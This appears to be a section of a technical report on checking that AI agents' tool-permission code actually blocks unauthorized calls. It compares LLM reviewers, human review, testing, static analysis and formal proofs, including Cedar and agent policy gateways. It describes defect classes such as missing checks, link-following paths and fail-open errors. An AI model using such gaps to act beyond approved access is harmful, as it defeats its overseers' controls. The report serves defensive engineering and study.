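Permission checks that look correct can mislead models as well as people. In one application, the code that deletes a user's access token checked whether the caller was allowed to delete it, but described the token using the caller's own identity, so the check always passed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reported no flaw when given an extract of this code, but Claude Code and Codex, which had the whole repository, found the defect. The researchers also altered real fixes so that the check remained but no longer worked. Of 31 such cases, Claude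 Code flagged 27, Codex flagged 30, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had only an extract, flagged 14.

FLINT limits the damage a misled model can do, because the model can raise a suspicion but cannot dismiss one by itself. The model proposes which accesses need a check and which statements provide it, and an ordinary program decides whether each statement really restricts the caller. The researchers used FLINT to find 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 popular applications, and they confirmed each with a working test on their own copy. Of these, 41 were checks on the wrong object and 40 were missing checks, so an authorization defect is about as likely to have a visible check as not.

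AI companies also report large numbers. Duarte and colleagues cite an April 2026 Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, which described thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in software already in use. Such totals show that a strong model with enough computing time can find defects that earlier reviewers and testers missed, but they do not give a detection rate.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole change

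Teams often want to use a model to decide whether a change is safe to merge, but models do this much less well. Shen and colleagues tested them on 90 changes that AI agents wrote for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a comparison with the official fix. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every change at three effort settings. They accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

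Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, another model judged that the bug report did not require the behaviour the stricter test checked. It found a clear requirement in only six cases, and Opus at its two higher settings accepted one of those. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest models do better when the requirement is explicit.

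A model can also describe a defect and still pass the change. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. Someone who read only the verdict would have missed the defect, so developers should read the remarks on permission code even when the verdict is "pass".

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Seven models were lenient and three were strict, and even the best accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of matched pairs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested models on code for designing computer chips. The models were too strict, rarely missing bugs but often rejecting correct designs. Asking them for their reasoning before the verdict improved their reviews most.

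*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured whether reviewers' comments identified one known defect in each of 174 changes. Google's Gemini Code Assist identified the defect in 8.1% of the changes, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. Useful comments are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer finds defects.

| Source and date | Reviewer | Wrong code caught | Correct code rejected |
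|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort | 22% | 6% |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, November 2026 | Four Claude models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3 | 5–23% | Not stated |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1, GPT-5.6 | Not stated | 41–58% |
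| Dong, November 2026 | GPT-5.6-terra, eight readings | 30% | 16% |
| Pereira and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | About 33% | Not measured |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because they come from different kinds of code. Most of the wrong code was hard to catch, since it had already passed ordinary tests or earlier review. Even so, acceptance by the best of these reviewers is modest evidence that a change is correct. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the usual tests are wrong. If incoming changes are wrong at that rate, about 8.8% of those that Opus 5.5 accepts at high effort would be wrong.

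Having a model read the same code repeatedly catches more faults but also blocks more correct code. Dong had GPT-5.6-terra read 110 faulty functions and 150 correct ones eight times each. A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions on average. The eight readings combined caught 30%, but they also blocked 16% of the correct functions. In a smaller experiment, adding one sentence that told the model to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty functions flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56.

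Three families of models entirely missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions. In 44 of those 57 cases, two models that Dong used as judges agreed that the written specification did not settle the correct behaviour. An AI reviewer of a permission check needs to be told which calls the check should refuse, because it can't reliably infer that from the code.

### When the reviewer resembles the author

People often argue that a model will miss the mistakes that a similar model wrote. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the reasoning. Suppose that the author and the reviewer each overlook a share *m* of possible defects. The share that gets past both is *m* × *m* if their oversights are independent, and *m* if they overlook exactly the same defects. With *m* at 50%, those shares are 25% and 50%.

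The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that whatever led a model to write a mistake also stops it from noticing the mistake when it reads the code. The second is that models from the same family share these tendencies more than models from different families do. The third is that the reviewer has only the code to go by, which is no longer true if a team gives it a specification or lets it run the code.

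The first premise is at best partly true. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a formal tool had proved vulnerable, and recognized 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. This figure would mean more with a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models that checked their own modernization of old Python code caught about 68% of the errors they had introduced, but one model caught all of its errors and another caught none. Some models correctly explained the language change that had broken their code, then concluded that the code still worked.

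*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by a different model, which the experiments above did not do. It used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. Each model reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, then returned a final program. The counts below are derived from the paper's paired comparisons.

| Drafts | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
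|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's 33 wrong drafts | 26 repaired | 21 repaired |
| GPT-5.5's 83 correct drafts | 5 broken | 6 broken |
| Claude's 10 wrong drafts | 3 repaired | 3 repaired |
| Claude's 106 correct drafts | 3 broken | 13 broken |

GPT-5.5 repaired fewer of its own mistakes than Claude did, as the argument predicts, but it was also the weaker programmer. If models were strongly blind to their own mistakes, GPT-5.5 should have repaired more of Claude's mistakes than Claude did, but each repaired three. Ten wrong drafts are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The clearest result is that a weaker reviewer from another company made good code worse. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the author.

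A second model can catch errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Opus 4.6, reviewing in a fresh session, found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Opus 4.6. The gain over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was small enough to be chance. On the programs alone, Opus 4.6 scored higher than any outside reviewer.

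Two sessions with the same model shared about 52% of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37% to 46%. This modest gap supports the second premise, but even different models were not independent. Two of them both missed 65 errors, while independent reviewers with the same totals would both have missed about 54. This may be because some errors are harder for any reader to see. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment also can't show whether a model misses its own accidental mistakes.

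Dong's comparison has a similar limitation. Over eight readings, a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code caught 26.4 percentage points fewer faulty functions than the outside reviewer. But it blocked far less correct code, so the two reviewers differed in strictness and settings as well as company. When Dong counted every finding instead of only the blocking ones, the same-company model caught more.

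People's mistakes overlap too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the best-known test, in which Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers write the same program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning. Two people who read the same vague description of a permission check may therefore make the same wrong assumption, as two copies of a model may.

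These studies lack the same measurements for human authors and reviewers, so they cannot directly compare human pairs with model pairs. The closest human evidence, from Chromium OS, points in the opposite direction. Reviewers there caught more security defects when they and the author had often reviewed each other's code, so familiarity with the author's habits seems to have helped more than any shared blind spots hurt.

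For permission code, the evidence favours using the most capable reviewer available, whichever company made it, and adding a different capable model if the team has the resources for a second review. *RTLReviewBench* also recommends combining different models rather than asking one model repeatedly. Either way, review helps little if the models have to guess what the check should refuse. A written specification gives them a standard, independent of the code's author, to compare the code with.

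## Testing and static analysis compared with review

A written specification also makes it possible to test a permission check. Since the 1970s, several groups of researchers have asked people to look for the same defects by reading code and by running it. The method that found more defects varied between experiments, but in most of them people missed about half of the defects or more with either method. There is much less evidence on vulnerabilities, and even less on agent software.

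### Reading against testing

The best-known experiment is by Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, which a journal published in 1987. They recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors, with an average of 10 years' experience, and 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland. Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

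- In code reading, the person worked out from the source code what each small piece did, combined these descriptions into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
- In functional testing, the person chose test inputs from the specification without seeing the code, then compared the program's output with what the specification required.
- In structural testing, the person chose inputs from the code so as to run every statement at least once. Only then did they receive the specification and check the output against it.

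The experiment used four programs of 145 to 365 lines: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling functions and a database of references. The programs contained 34 faults, some left by the original programmers and some planted. The code had no comments, which made it harder to read.

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | 4.1 faults per program, 1.9 an hour | 4.5 faults, 1.6 an hour | 3.3 faults, 1.4 an hour |
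| 13 students | 3.0 faults, 0.6 an hour | 3.8 faults, 1.2 an hour | 3.1 faults, 1.2 an hour |
| 32 professionals | 5.1 faults, 3.3 an hour | 4.5 faults, 1.8 an hour | 3.3 faults, 1.8 an hour |

The professionals found roughly 60% of the faults by reading, 50% by functional testing and 39% by structural testing, calculated from the differences that Basili and Selby report. Reading took no longer than testing, so it also found the most faults per hour. These results surprised the professionals, who had mostly used functional testing before and believed it was the most effective. In the larger student group, reading and functional testing were about equal and structural testing was worse. The smaller student group showed no significant difference between the methods in the number of faults found.

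Across all 74 people, each method was better at finding some kinds of fault than others.

| Kind of fault | Faults | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34 | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Something missing from the code | 10 | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| Control (the program takes the wrong branch) | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Interface (wrong assumptions about another part of the program) | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
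| Computation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |

A permission check with a wrong condition is a control fault, and functional testing found more of those than the other methods did. A tool that never calls the check, or passes it the wrong value, has something closer to an interface fault, and code readers found the most of those. That is mildly encouraging for review, since Porter, Siy and Votta suspected that inspections are poor at finding interface defects. But six of the 13 interface faults were in the list-handling program, and all six seem to come from one misunderstanding about where a list ends, so a reader who spotted one could easily have spotted the rest. All four programs were also short enough to read in one sitting.

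The testers' inputs made only 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers noticed only 70% of those, so they found about 48% of all the faults. For a permission check, a test program can prevent most visible faults from going unnoticed, because it compares each result with a decision written down in advance instead of relying on a person to spot a wrong answer.

Structural testing did badly even though the professionals' tests ran 97% of the statements on average. Basili and Selby found no correlation between this coverage and the number of faults found. Coverage is even less informative about a missing check, because a missing check has no lines to run. For example, if a restore tool never asks for approval, any test that restores a backup covers every line of the tool.

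The professionals also overestimated their success, finding about half of the faults but estimating that they had found 75%. Code readers' estimates followed their actual results fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79), while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their actual results. A tester's confidence that a permission check is sound is therefore weak evidence, and a code reader's is only somewhat better.

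### Why other experiments disagree

Researchers ran similar experiments before and after this one. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes several of them side by side.

| Experiment | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 1976 | 39 students and professionals | Reading found fewer defects than testing |
| Glenford Myers, 1978 | 59 IBM employees | No significant difference; on average they found a third of the known faults |
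| Basili and Selby, 1984 | 32 professionals | Reading found the most |
| Kamsties and Lott, 1995 | 50 students | No significant difference in failures found; about half found on average |
| Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, eight replications | 455 students | Reading 47%, functional testing 79%, structural testing 78% |

In Myers's experiment, individuals tested a 63-statement program with 15 faults, while teams of three reviewed it. The teams found no more faults than individual testers and took the most time per fault. This fits the Lucent results, in which adding reviewers helped only up to a point. However, Myers did not assign people at random, and the groups differed in experience.

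Kamsties and Lott had people detect failures and trace each one to the faulty code. Code readers took a long time to find an inconsistency but then needed little extra time to locate the fault. Functional testers had to search the code for the fault after detecting a failure, but they were still the fastest overall.

The largest disagreement is with *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, by Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, in which students scored 79% for testing and 47% for reading. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Testers got credit for writing a test that would expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the wrong output, while readers got credit only for reporting the fault. Basili and Selby required testers to notice the fault too. If the students had noticed 70% of the faults they exposed, as Basili and Selby's testers did, their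 testing score would have been about 55%.

Structural testing probably improved because Juristo and colleagues asked for tests that took every branch, while Basili and Selby asked only for tests that ran every statement. One test can run every statement in an `if` with no `else` without trying the case where the condition is false. Permission checks often contain such conditions, so branch coverage is a better measure for them than statement coverage.

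Experience may explain some of the remaining differences in results. Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues compared several of these experiments in *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques* and noted that only Basili and Selby had treated experience as a variable. Basili and Selby's professionals did best by reading code, while most of the other experiments relied on students. Basili and Selby suggested that Hetzel and Myers had used different reading methods from theirs, but this is doubtful in Hetzel's case, because Lott and Rombach describe his readers as also working from the smallest pieces of code up to the whole program.

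Detection rates also depend on the program being read. In all six replications that included reading, students read one of the three programs more successfully than the other two, and the researchers found nothing in its design to explain why. A team therefore can't apply a detection rate from any of these experiments to its own permission code.

The case for using both methods is stronger than the case for choosing one over the other. If reading finds 54% of the faults and functional testing finds 55%, and the two miss faults independently, together they find 1 − 0.46 × 0.45, or 79%. If they miss the same faults, together they find only 55%. The true figure is probably in between, since readers did better on interface faults and testers on control faults.

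### Finding vulnerabilities

Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), compared how well code review and testing find vulnerabilities. In an earlier programming contest, nine professional teams had 30 hours each to build the same small website, three in Perl, three in Java and three in PHP. Finifter read all nine versions, about 21,000 lines, in 26 hours and confirmed each suspected vulnerability with a working demonstration. The researchers then ran Burp Suite Professional, a program that probes a running website without seeing its code, and checked its findings by hand.

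Manual review found more vulnerabilities than the automated tool, but the two were complementary. A reviewer who knew security read each program in full with a list of likely flaws and took as long as seemed necessary, which is not much like the ordinary review of a change. The result therefore supports a dedicated security review of permission code more than it supports routine approvals.

Finifter's reading speed ranged from 302 to 1,605 lines an hour and had almost no correlation (0.07) with the number of vulnerabilities found. This does not contradict Kemerer and Paulk's finding that slow readers catch more, because there were only nine reviews, all by one person, and the number of vulnerabilities found also depends on how many the code contained.

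Finifter and Wagner also compared the protection built into each team's web framework. Automatic protection seemed to work well, but protection that developers had to remember to call each time was of little value. Nine programs are a small sample, but this is some evidence for sending every tool call through one central permission check instead of relying on each tool's author to call the check.

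In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) compared four methods on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They repeated a design that Austin and colleagues had tried on systems of under 500,000 lines. In two of the methods, people attacked the running system, either by following planned tests or by exploring freely. The other two were automated probing from outside and static analysis.

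Elder and colleagues compared four methods of finding vulnerabilities. Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, while free exploration found more severe ones, and each method found some that the other three missed. The manual methods found at least as many per hour as the automated ones, probably because people have to sort through what a tool reports. Elder and colleagues conclude that an organization that wants to find "all" vulnerabilities needs to use as many methods as its resources allow. The study did not include code review, so it doesn't measure how much a reviewer would have added. It does show that a clean result from one method doesn't rule out vulnerabilities that another would find.

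### Testing every case

Testing can sometimes try every possible case, which no reader can do reliably. Suppose an agent has 12 tools. A tool call can come from the user's own session, a scheduled task, or a message from somebody else. An approval can be in four states: never given, given for this call, stored for the session, or withdrawn. If the permission decision depends on nothing else, there are 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 cases.

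Someone writes down the correct decision for each case, and a short program compares them all with what the check does:

```
for tool in tools:                      # 12
    for caller in callers:              # 3
        for state in approval_states:   # 4
            result = decide(tool, caller, state)
            require(result == expected[tool, caller, state])
```

If a permission check is ordinary code and small enough to test on every input, the test takes a fraction of a second, so the team can run it on every change. Covering every input of a larger function usually takes a formal proof.

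A reviewer has to confirm two things before relying on the test. First, the function must depend only on these three values. If it also reads the time, a global setting or the result of an earlier call, the loop's 144 cases cover only some of the possible inputs. Second, the table of correct decisions must come from the specification. If a developer generates it by running the code and saving the answers, the test will pass even where the code was already wrong. OpenClaw's test for matching people by user name had this weakness, because it checked that the code followed a rule that was itself the defect.

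A person can review the test's table of expected decisions far more easily than the code. If every case defaults to refusal except 25, a reviewer has 25 lines to question, each a statement like "a scheduled task may read files without approval". The reviewer doesn't have to work out the order in which rules apply, because the test does that.

Trying every case remains practical with a few more settings. Ten on/off options multiply the 144 cases by 1,024 to give 147,456, which a computer can still try quickly. Text input makes this impractical. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of exactly 20 lower-case letters, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 600 trillion years. Real shell commands are longer and use more characters. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to software engineering, notes that a complete set of tests can generally be considered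 infinite, so testers have to choose a subset.

Testing the 144 cases in the table can therefore show whether a scheduled task may use the shell tool, but not whether the allowlist correctly judges every command the task might send. This is a reason to give agents narrower tools. A tool that restarts one of five named services has 60 cases to test, given five possible arguments, three callers and four approval states. A shell tool that can do the same job accepts too many possible commands to test them all.

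### Tests of refusal

Most tests confirm that software does what its users want. They seldom reveal a missing permission check, because a tool that skips the check still completes its task. Testers also tend to use ordinary inputs. In Myers's study, experienced programmers who knew they were looking for faults largely ignored unconventional inputs.

A refusal test requests a tool call that the specification forbids, then confirms that the software reported a refusal and that nothing happened. The second check matters because code can perform an action and then report a refusal. For a tool that writes files, the test can record the contents of a scratch folder, request an unapproved write, and check that the contents have not changed.

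The test should make the request through the same entry point the agent uses, and should take its list of tools from the agent itself so that developers don't have to remember to add a test for each new tool. It should expect a refusal for any tool that has no entry in the table of correct decisions. If a developer adds a backup tool that overwrites files without asking, the test then fails the first time it runs, even if the reviewer saw nothing wrong. The test still can't detect effects it doesn't check for, such as a message sent over the network, and it misses any path to an action that doesn't go through a listed tool.

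Error handling needs its own tests. The tester deliberately makes the stored approvals unreadable, lets the permission prompt time out, or returns an answer in the wrong format. The permission check should refuse the action each time.

When a language model decides whether to permit a tool call, the same request may get different answers on different runs. A tester can replace the model with a stand-in that returns "allow", "deny", nothing or nonsense, and confirm that only "allow" lets the call run. This tests the surrounding code, but assessing the model's judgment requires measuring its error rate, like the ones Anthropic published for its classifier.

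### Random inputs

A program can test arguments such as file paths with randomly generated inputs. Nobody can write down the right answer for thousands of unpredictable inputs, so the tester states a property that must hold for all of them. For a file tool, the property might be that no file changes unless the user approved a write to that file. The program then generates random sequences of actions, such as approving a file, writing to another, withdrawing an approval or reopening a session, and checks the property after each one. These sequences can reach states that a person would not think to set up, which helps find approvals that last too long.

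If a share *p* of the generated inputs would expose a defect, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, 1,000 tests miss the defect 37% of the time and 5,000 tests miss it less than 1% of the time. However, *p* depends on the generator. If the generator never creates a link from one file to another, *p* is zero for every defect that involves links, and a million passing tests provide no evidence about those defects. When a team reports that random tests passed, a reviewer should ask what the generator can't produce.

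### Breaking the check on purpose

Tests can pass because the code is right or because the tests are too weak to catch a mistake. To check for weak tests, a developer can deliberately introduce a mistake into the permission check and run the tests. If they all still pass, the tests have a gap. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and tools can make many such changes automatically.

For the invented `write_file` tool, the four kinds of mistake that reviewers find hard to see suggest four deliberate changes.

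| Deliberate change | Test that should then fail |
|---|---|
| Remove the call to the check | Request a write without approval and confirm that the file is unchanged |
| Check the path as typed instead of the file it leads to | Write through a link and compare the file named in the prompt with the file that changed |
| Allow the write when the check meets an error | Make the stored approvals unreadable and expect a refusal |
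| Store approval for the whole folder | Approve one file, write to its neighbour, and expect a new prompt |

Introducing deliberate mistakes is a much better measure of a test suite than statement coverage. A suite could run every line of `write_file` and catch none of these four changes if it requested only writes that the user had approved. The method still tests only for errors that somebody thought to introduce, and it can't reveal that the specification itself allows too much.

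### Static analysis with rules for agent software

Static analysis works without anyone choosing inputs, but its results depend on the patterns it searches for. Duarte and colleagues found that Semgrep and CodeQL detected none of 30 access-control vulnerabilities in web applications. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the 446 OpenClaw advisories with source code, tested whether better rules would help. In June 2026 their rule set, ClawAudit, had 47 new rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL.

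The rules were written using only the 229 advisories published before April 2026, then run once on the 217 published later. On the later advisories, they raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Results on the earlier advisories were similar, so the rules did not simply fit the examples used to write them.

Without the new rules, Semgrep and CodeQL found mostly different defects. Semgrep detected 47 of the 217 advisories and CodeQL detected 30, but only nine were found by both. Together they detected 68, less than a third, even though Semgrep used about 2,800 rules.

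The improvement varied by type of defect. The percentages below cover all 446 advisories, including those from which the researchers derived the rules.

| Class of weakness | Advisories | Semgrep, before and after | CodeQL, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect authorization | 77 | 23%, 58% | 9%, 81% |
| Missing authorization, first catalogue entry | 18 | 17%, 67% | 0%, 83% |
| Missing authorization, second catalogue entry | 10 | 10%, 50% | 0%, 40% |
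| Path leading outside the permitted folder | 31 | 16%, 84% | 16%, 81% |
| Link leading to another file | 15 | 0%, 87% | 20%, 87% |
| Change between the check and the action | 10 | 10%, 90% | 30%, 90% |
| Incomplete list of forbidden items | 16 | 12.5%, 37.5% | 12.5%, 50% |

Many of the rules flag a risky operation when its function doesn't call a known safeguard, such as a check that a path stays inside the permitted folder. CodeQL did better on most authorization defects because it can recognize a safeguard called through a helper. Neither tool did well on incomplete lists because nothing in the code marks a missing item.

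These detection rates are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues counted a defect as detected if a tool reported anything in any file that the fix later changed, even if the report concerned something else. They acknowledge that this can overcount, and the problem is greater for a rule set that reports a lot. On the current OpenClaw code, the CodeQL version produced 3,756 findings in a project of 16,433 files, about one for every four files, so a defect whose fix changed several files had a fair chance of being counted as detected by accident. Zhang and colleagues also did not run the rules on the repaired versions. Semgrep's ordinary rules did badly in that comparison on Yang and colleagues' web applications.

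False alarms are the main practical problem. One reviewer examined 25 findings from each tool on the live code and judged three from each (12%) to be correct. A correct finding here means only that the code matched the rule's pattern, not that a vulnerability was confirmed. At five minutes each, checking all 3,756 CodeQL findings would take more than 300 hours. A team that can't spare the time will probably start to ignore the tool, as people do with permission prompts.

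All six correct findings in the sample of 50 came from six narrow rules, including one for authorization functions that allow access by default and one for a sandbox that is off by default. The rules that produced the most findings gave no correct ones in the sample. Many of them use a variable's name to infer whether an outsider controls its value, and they often miss safeguards in other functions. The sample is small, but it suggests that a team should start with a few narrow rules.

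A static analyzer can also fail unnoticed. On the live OpenClaw code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries each failed to finish within four hours. If a team's software treats an unfinished query as one that found nothing, its static analysis fails open, like a badly written permission check.

Rules written for a specific project can avoid much of the guesswork, because its developers know the names of their functions. If only the central permission code is supposed to call `disk_write`, a rule can report every call from anywhere else without guessing who controls a variable. Exceptions should be rare enough for a person to examine. The rule would have flagged the backup tool as soon as a developer proposed it. But it finds only calls to functions on its list, so it would miss a tool that writes files through an outside library or a shell command until someone adds those routes.

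## What a formal proof of a permission check establishes

A formal proof is well suited to the claim that no unauthorized call can run because it covers every input its specification describes, whereas static analysis finds the patterns its rules describe. However, "formally verified" can refer to several different results, and a team can have one without the others.

### Three claims to prove

Suppose a team writes its agent's permissions as a policy, a list of rules kept apart from the rest of the software. A program, the evaluator, applies the rules to each tool call. The team could try to prove three things:

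- The policy has a certain property, such as never allowing a write outside the project folder.
- The evaluator is correct, meaning that it returns "allow" exactly when the rules allow the call.
- Mediation is complete: every tool call reaches the evaluator, a tool runs only if the answer is "allow", and the call that runs is the one the evaluator judged.

The claim that no unauthorized call can run depends on all three.

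| What the team proves | Mistake this rules out | Mistake this leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the policy | A rule that allows writes outside the project folder | An evaluator that misapplies the rules |
| Correctness of the evaluator | An error inside the evaluator that turns into "allow" | A rule that allows too much |
| Complete mediation | A backup tool that never asks | A wrong decision by the evaluator |

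The three claims also need different tools. Rules are usually short and contain no loops, so an automatic solver can often answer questions about them in milliseconds. An evaluator is an ordinary program, and proving it correct usually takes a proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof that a person or an AI has written. Complete mediation is the hardest of the three to prove because it depends on the whole application and the operating system.

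### Asking a solver for a forbidden write

An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula about text, numbers and other data, and searches for values that make it true. Suppose the project folder is `/work/app`, and the policy allows a write if the path begins with `/work/app`. The property "every allowed write lies inside the project folder" becomes a formula over all requests *r*, where the arrow means "implies":

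```
for every r:  write(r) and allowed(r)  →  inside(r)

allowed(r) = path(r) begins with "/work/app"
inside(r)  = path(r) begins with "/work/app/"
```

There are infinitely many paths, so the solver can't go through them one at a time. The developer instead asks it for one request that breaks the property:

```
write(r)
and path(r) begins with "/work/app"
and path(r) does not begin with "/work/app/"
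```

The solver might return a write to `/work/app-old/notes.txt`, which is in a neighbouring folder whose name starts with the same characters. The developer adds the missing slash to the rule and runs the solver again. The formula now requires the path both to begin with `/work/app/` and not to begin with it, so the solver reports no solution. This proves the property for paths of every length.

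The proof is about the text of the path, so if a file in the project folder is a link to a file elsewhere, the write lands outside the folder and the theorem is still true. The evaluator has to receive the path that `resolve` returns, as it did in the correct version of the invented `write_file`. The solver did not check whether it does, which is a question about mediation.

### How Amazon built Cedar

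Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing authorization policies. Each policy permits or forbids certain actions by certain users on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, and it denies all other requests.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe the process, which has three steps:

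1. The team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The model covers the evaluator, the authorizer (which combines the policies' results into a decision) and the validator (which checks policies for mistakes before use). It is 1,673 lines long, and it runs.
2. They proved properties of the model in another 5,714 lines, which a computer can check in about three minutes.
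3. They wrote the production code separately in Rust, a language suited to fast and reliable software. Every day they give the Rust code and the model the same randomly generated inputs, millions of them, and look for differences. Where no model exists, as for the parser that reads policy text, they test stated properties instead.

The theorems about Cedar show, among other things, that a forbid policy that applies always overrides a permit, that a request no policy permits is always denied, and that the order in which Cedar evaluates policies never changes the decision. A reviewer of Cedar policies therefore doesn't have to keep track of the order of checks, unlike a reviewer of the Claude Agent SDK.

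| Step | Bugs found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the proofs | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparing the Rust authorizer and evaluator with the model | 6 | Rust accepted a number format in internet addresses that the model rejected |
| Comparing the Rust validator with the model | 4 | Rust rejected certain valid policies |
| Testing that policies the validator accepts cause no type errors | 3 | The validator ignored part of some type names |
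| Testing the parser | 6 | The parser misread certain text patterns |
| Testing the formatter, which tidies policy text | 2 | The formatter deleted comments |

The proofs found four bugs, all in the validator, and the random tests found 21. The tests were unlikely to find the bug that made the validator run forever, because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. But they also covered code that had no model. Several of the 21 bugs were trivial, such as different names for the same function, and in one the model was wrong and the Rust code was right. Disselkoen and colleagues say the process catches subtle bugs that code review and unit tests miss, but they don't report how many bugs reviewers caught, so the figures don't show how it compares with review.

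AWS has also verified the translation from Cedar policies to solver formulas. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that this took 158 hours of modelling and 505 hours of proof, which exposed subtle errors in the translation. Modelling and proving five kinds of policy analysis then took one working day. The analyses can determine whether a set of policies denies everything, allows everything, or allows the same requests as another set. In a trial on eight example applications, they found likely mistakes in three.

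Torlak's example shows why the translation needs care. A policy lets all users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and the analysis checks whether the policy denies every request. The solver finds an allowed request, in which Alice takes a course named "Lean 101". But its answer also makes one course category its own ancestor, which can't happen in a real application. To keep the problem solvable, the formula rules out such loops only for the items that the policies can reach. Another component therefore turns the answer into a possible request. Torlak proved that the result is a real violation, but the solver is unverified.

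The analysis gives policy authors what AWS calls soundness and completeness. If it confirms a property, the property holds in every scenario, and if it reports a violation, the violation occurs in at least one scenario.

### Cedar policies for AI agents

AWS also uses Cedar to control AI agents. Customers of its agent-hosting service can attach Cedar policies to a gateway between an agent and its tools, a feature that became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway blocks every call by default and checks each one against the policies, which are outside the agent's code.

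The solver helps reviewers most when a change looks harmless. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. A developer narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The added condition looks stricter, but it shrinks the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule refused. The analysis compares the two versions over all requests and marks the new one "more permissive". The reviewer then only has to decide whether the company wants the change.

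Cedar judges each request by itself, but InfoQ (2026) notes that the limits teams want often concern a sequence of actions, such as getting approval before acting or keeping a running total under a cap. AWS has since built Dogwood, a language based on Cedar for rules that depend on earlier events in a session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood also denies by default.

### Verified permission checks in agent research

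Research proposals for agent permissions have used formal methods more for writing policies than for enforcing them. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 11 base their policy specifications on formal methods. Some label data as public or private and restrict where each kind can go, some use a policy language with strict types, and one uses a solver to find the smallest set of permissions a task needs. Seven of the 11 are also among the 12 that enforce policies with fixed code, but none has a proof that its enforcement is correct. Two, f-secure and FORGE, have formal analyses of their architecture, but their code is unverified.

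Two systems published after the survey go further. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language whose core, written in Lean, checks each tool call before the tool runs. The proofs are about the functions that run in production, so there is no separate implementation to compare with a model. One theorem shows that if the application requires approval, each approval covers a single call with exact arguments, and the call uses it up even if the tool then fails. This prevents an approval from being extended to other calls or arguments after the user gives it, provided that all protected calls go through the monitor and run one at a time.

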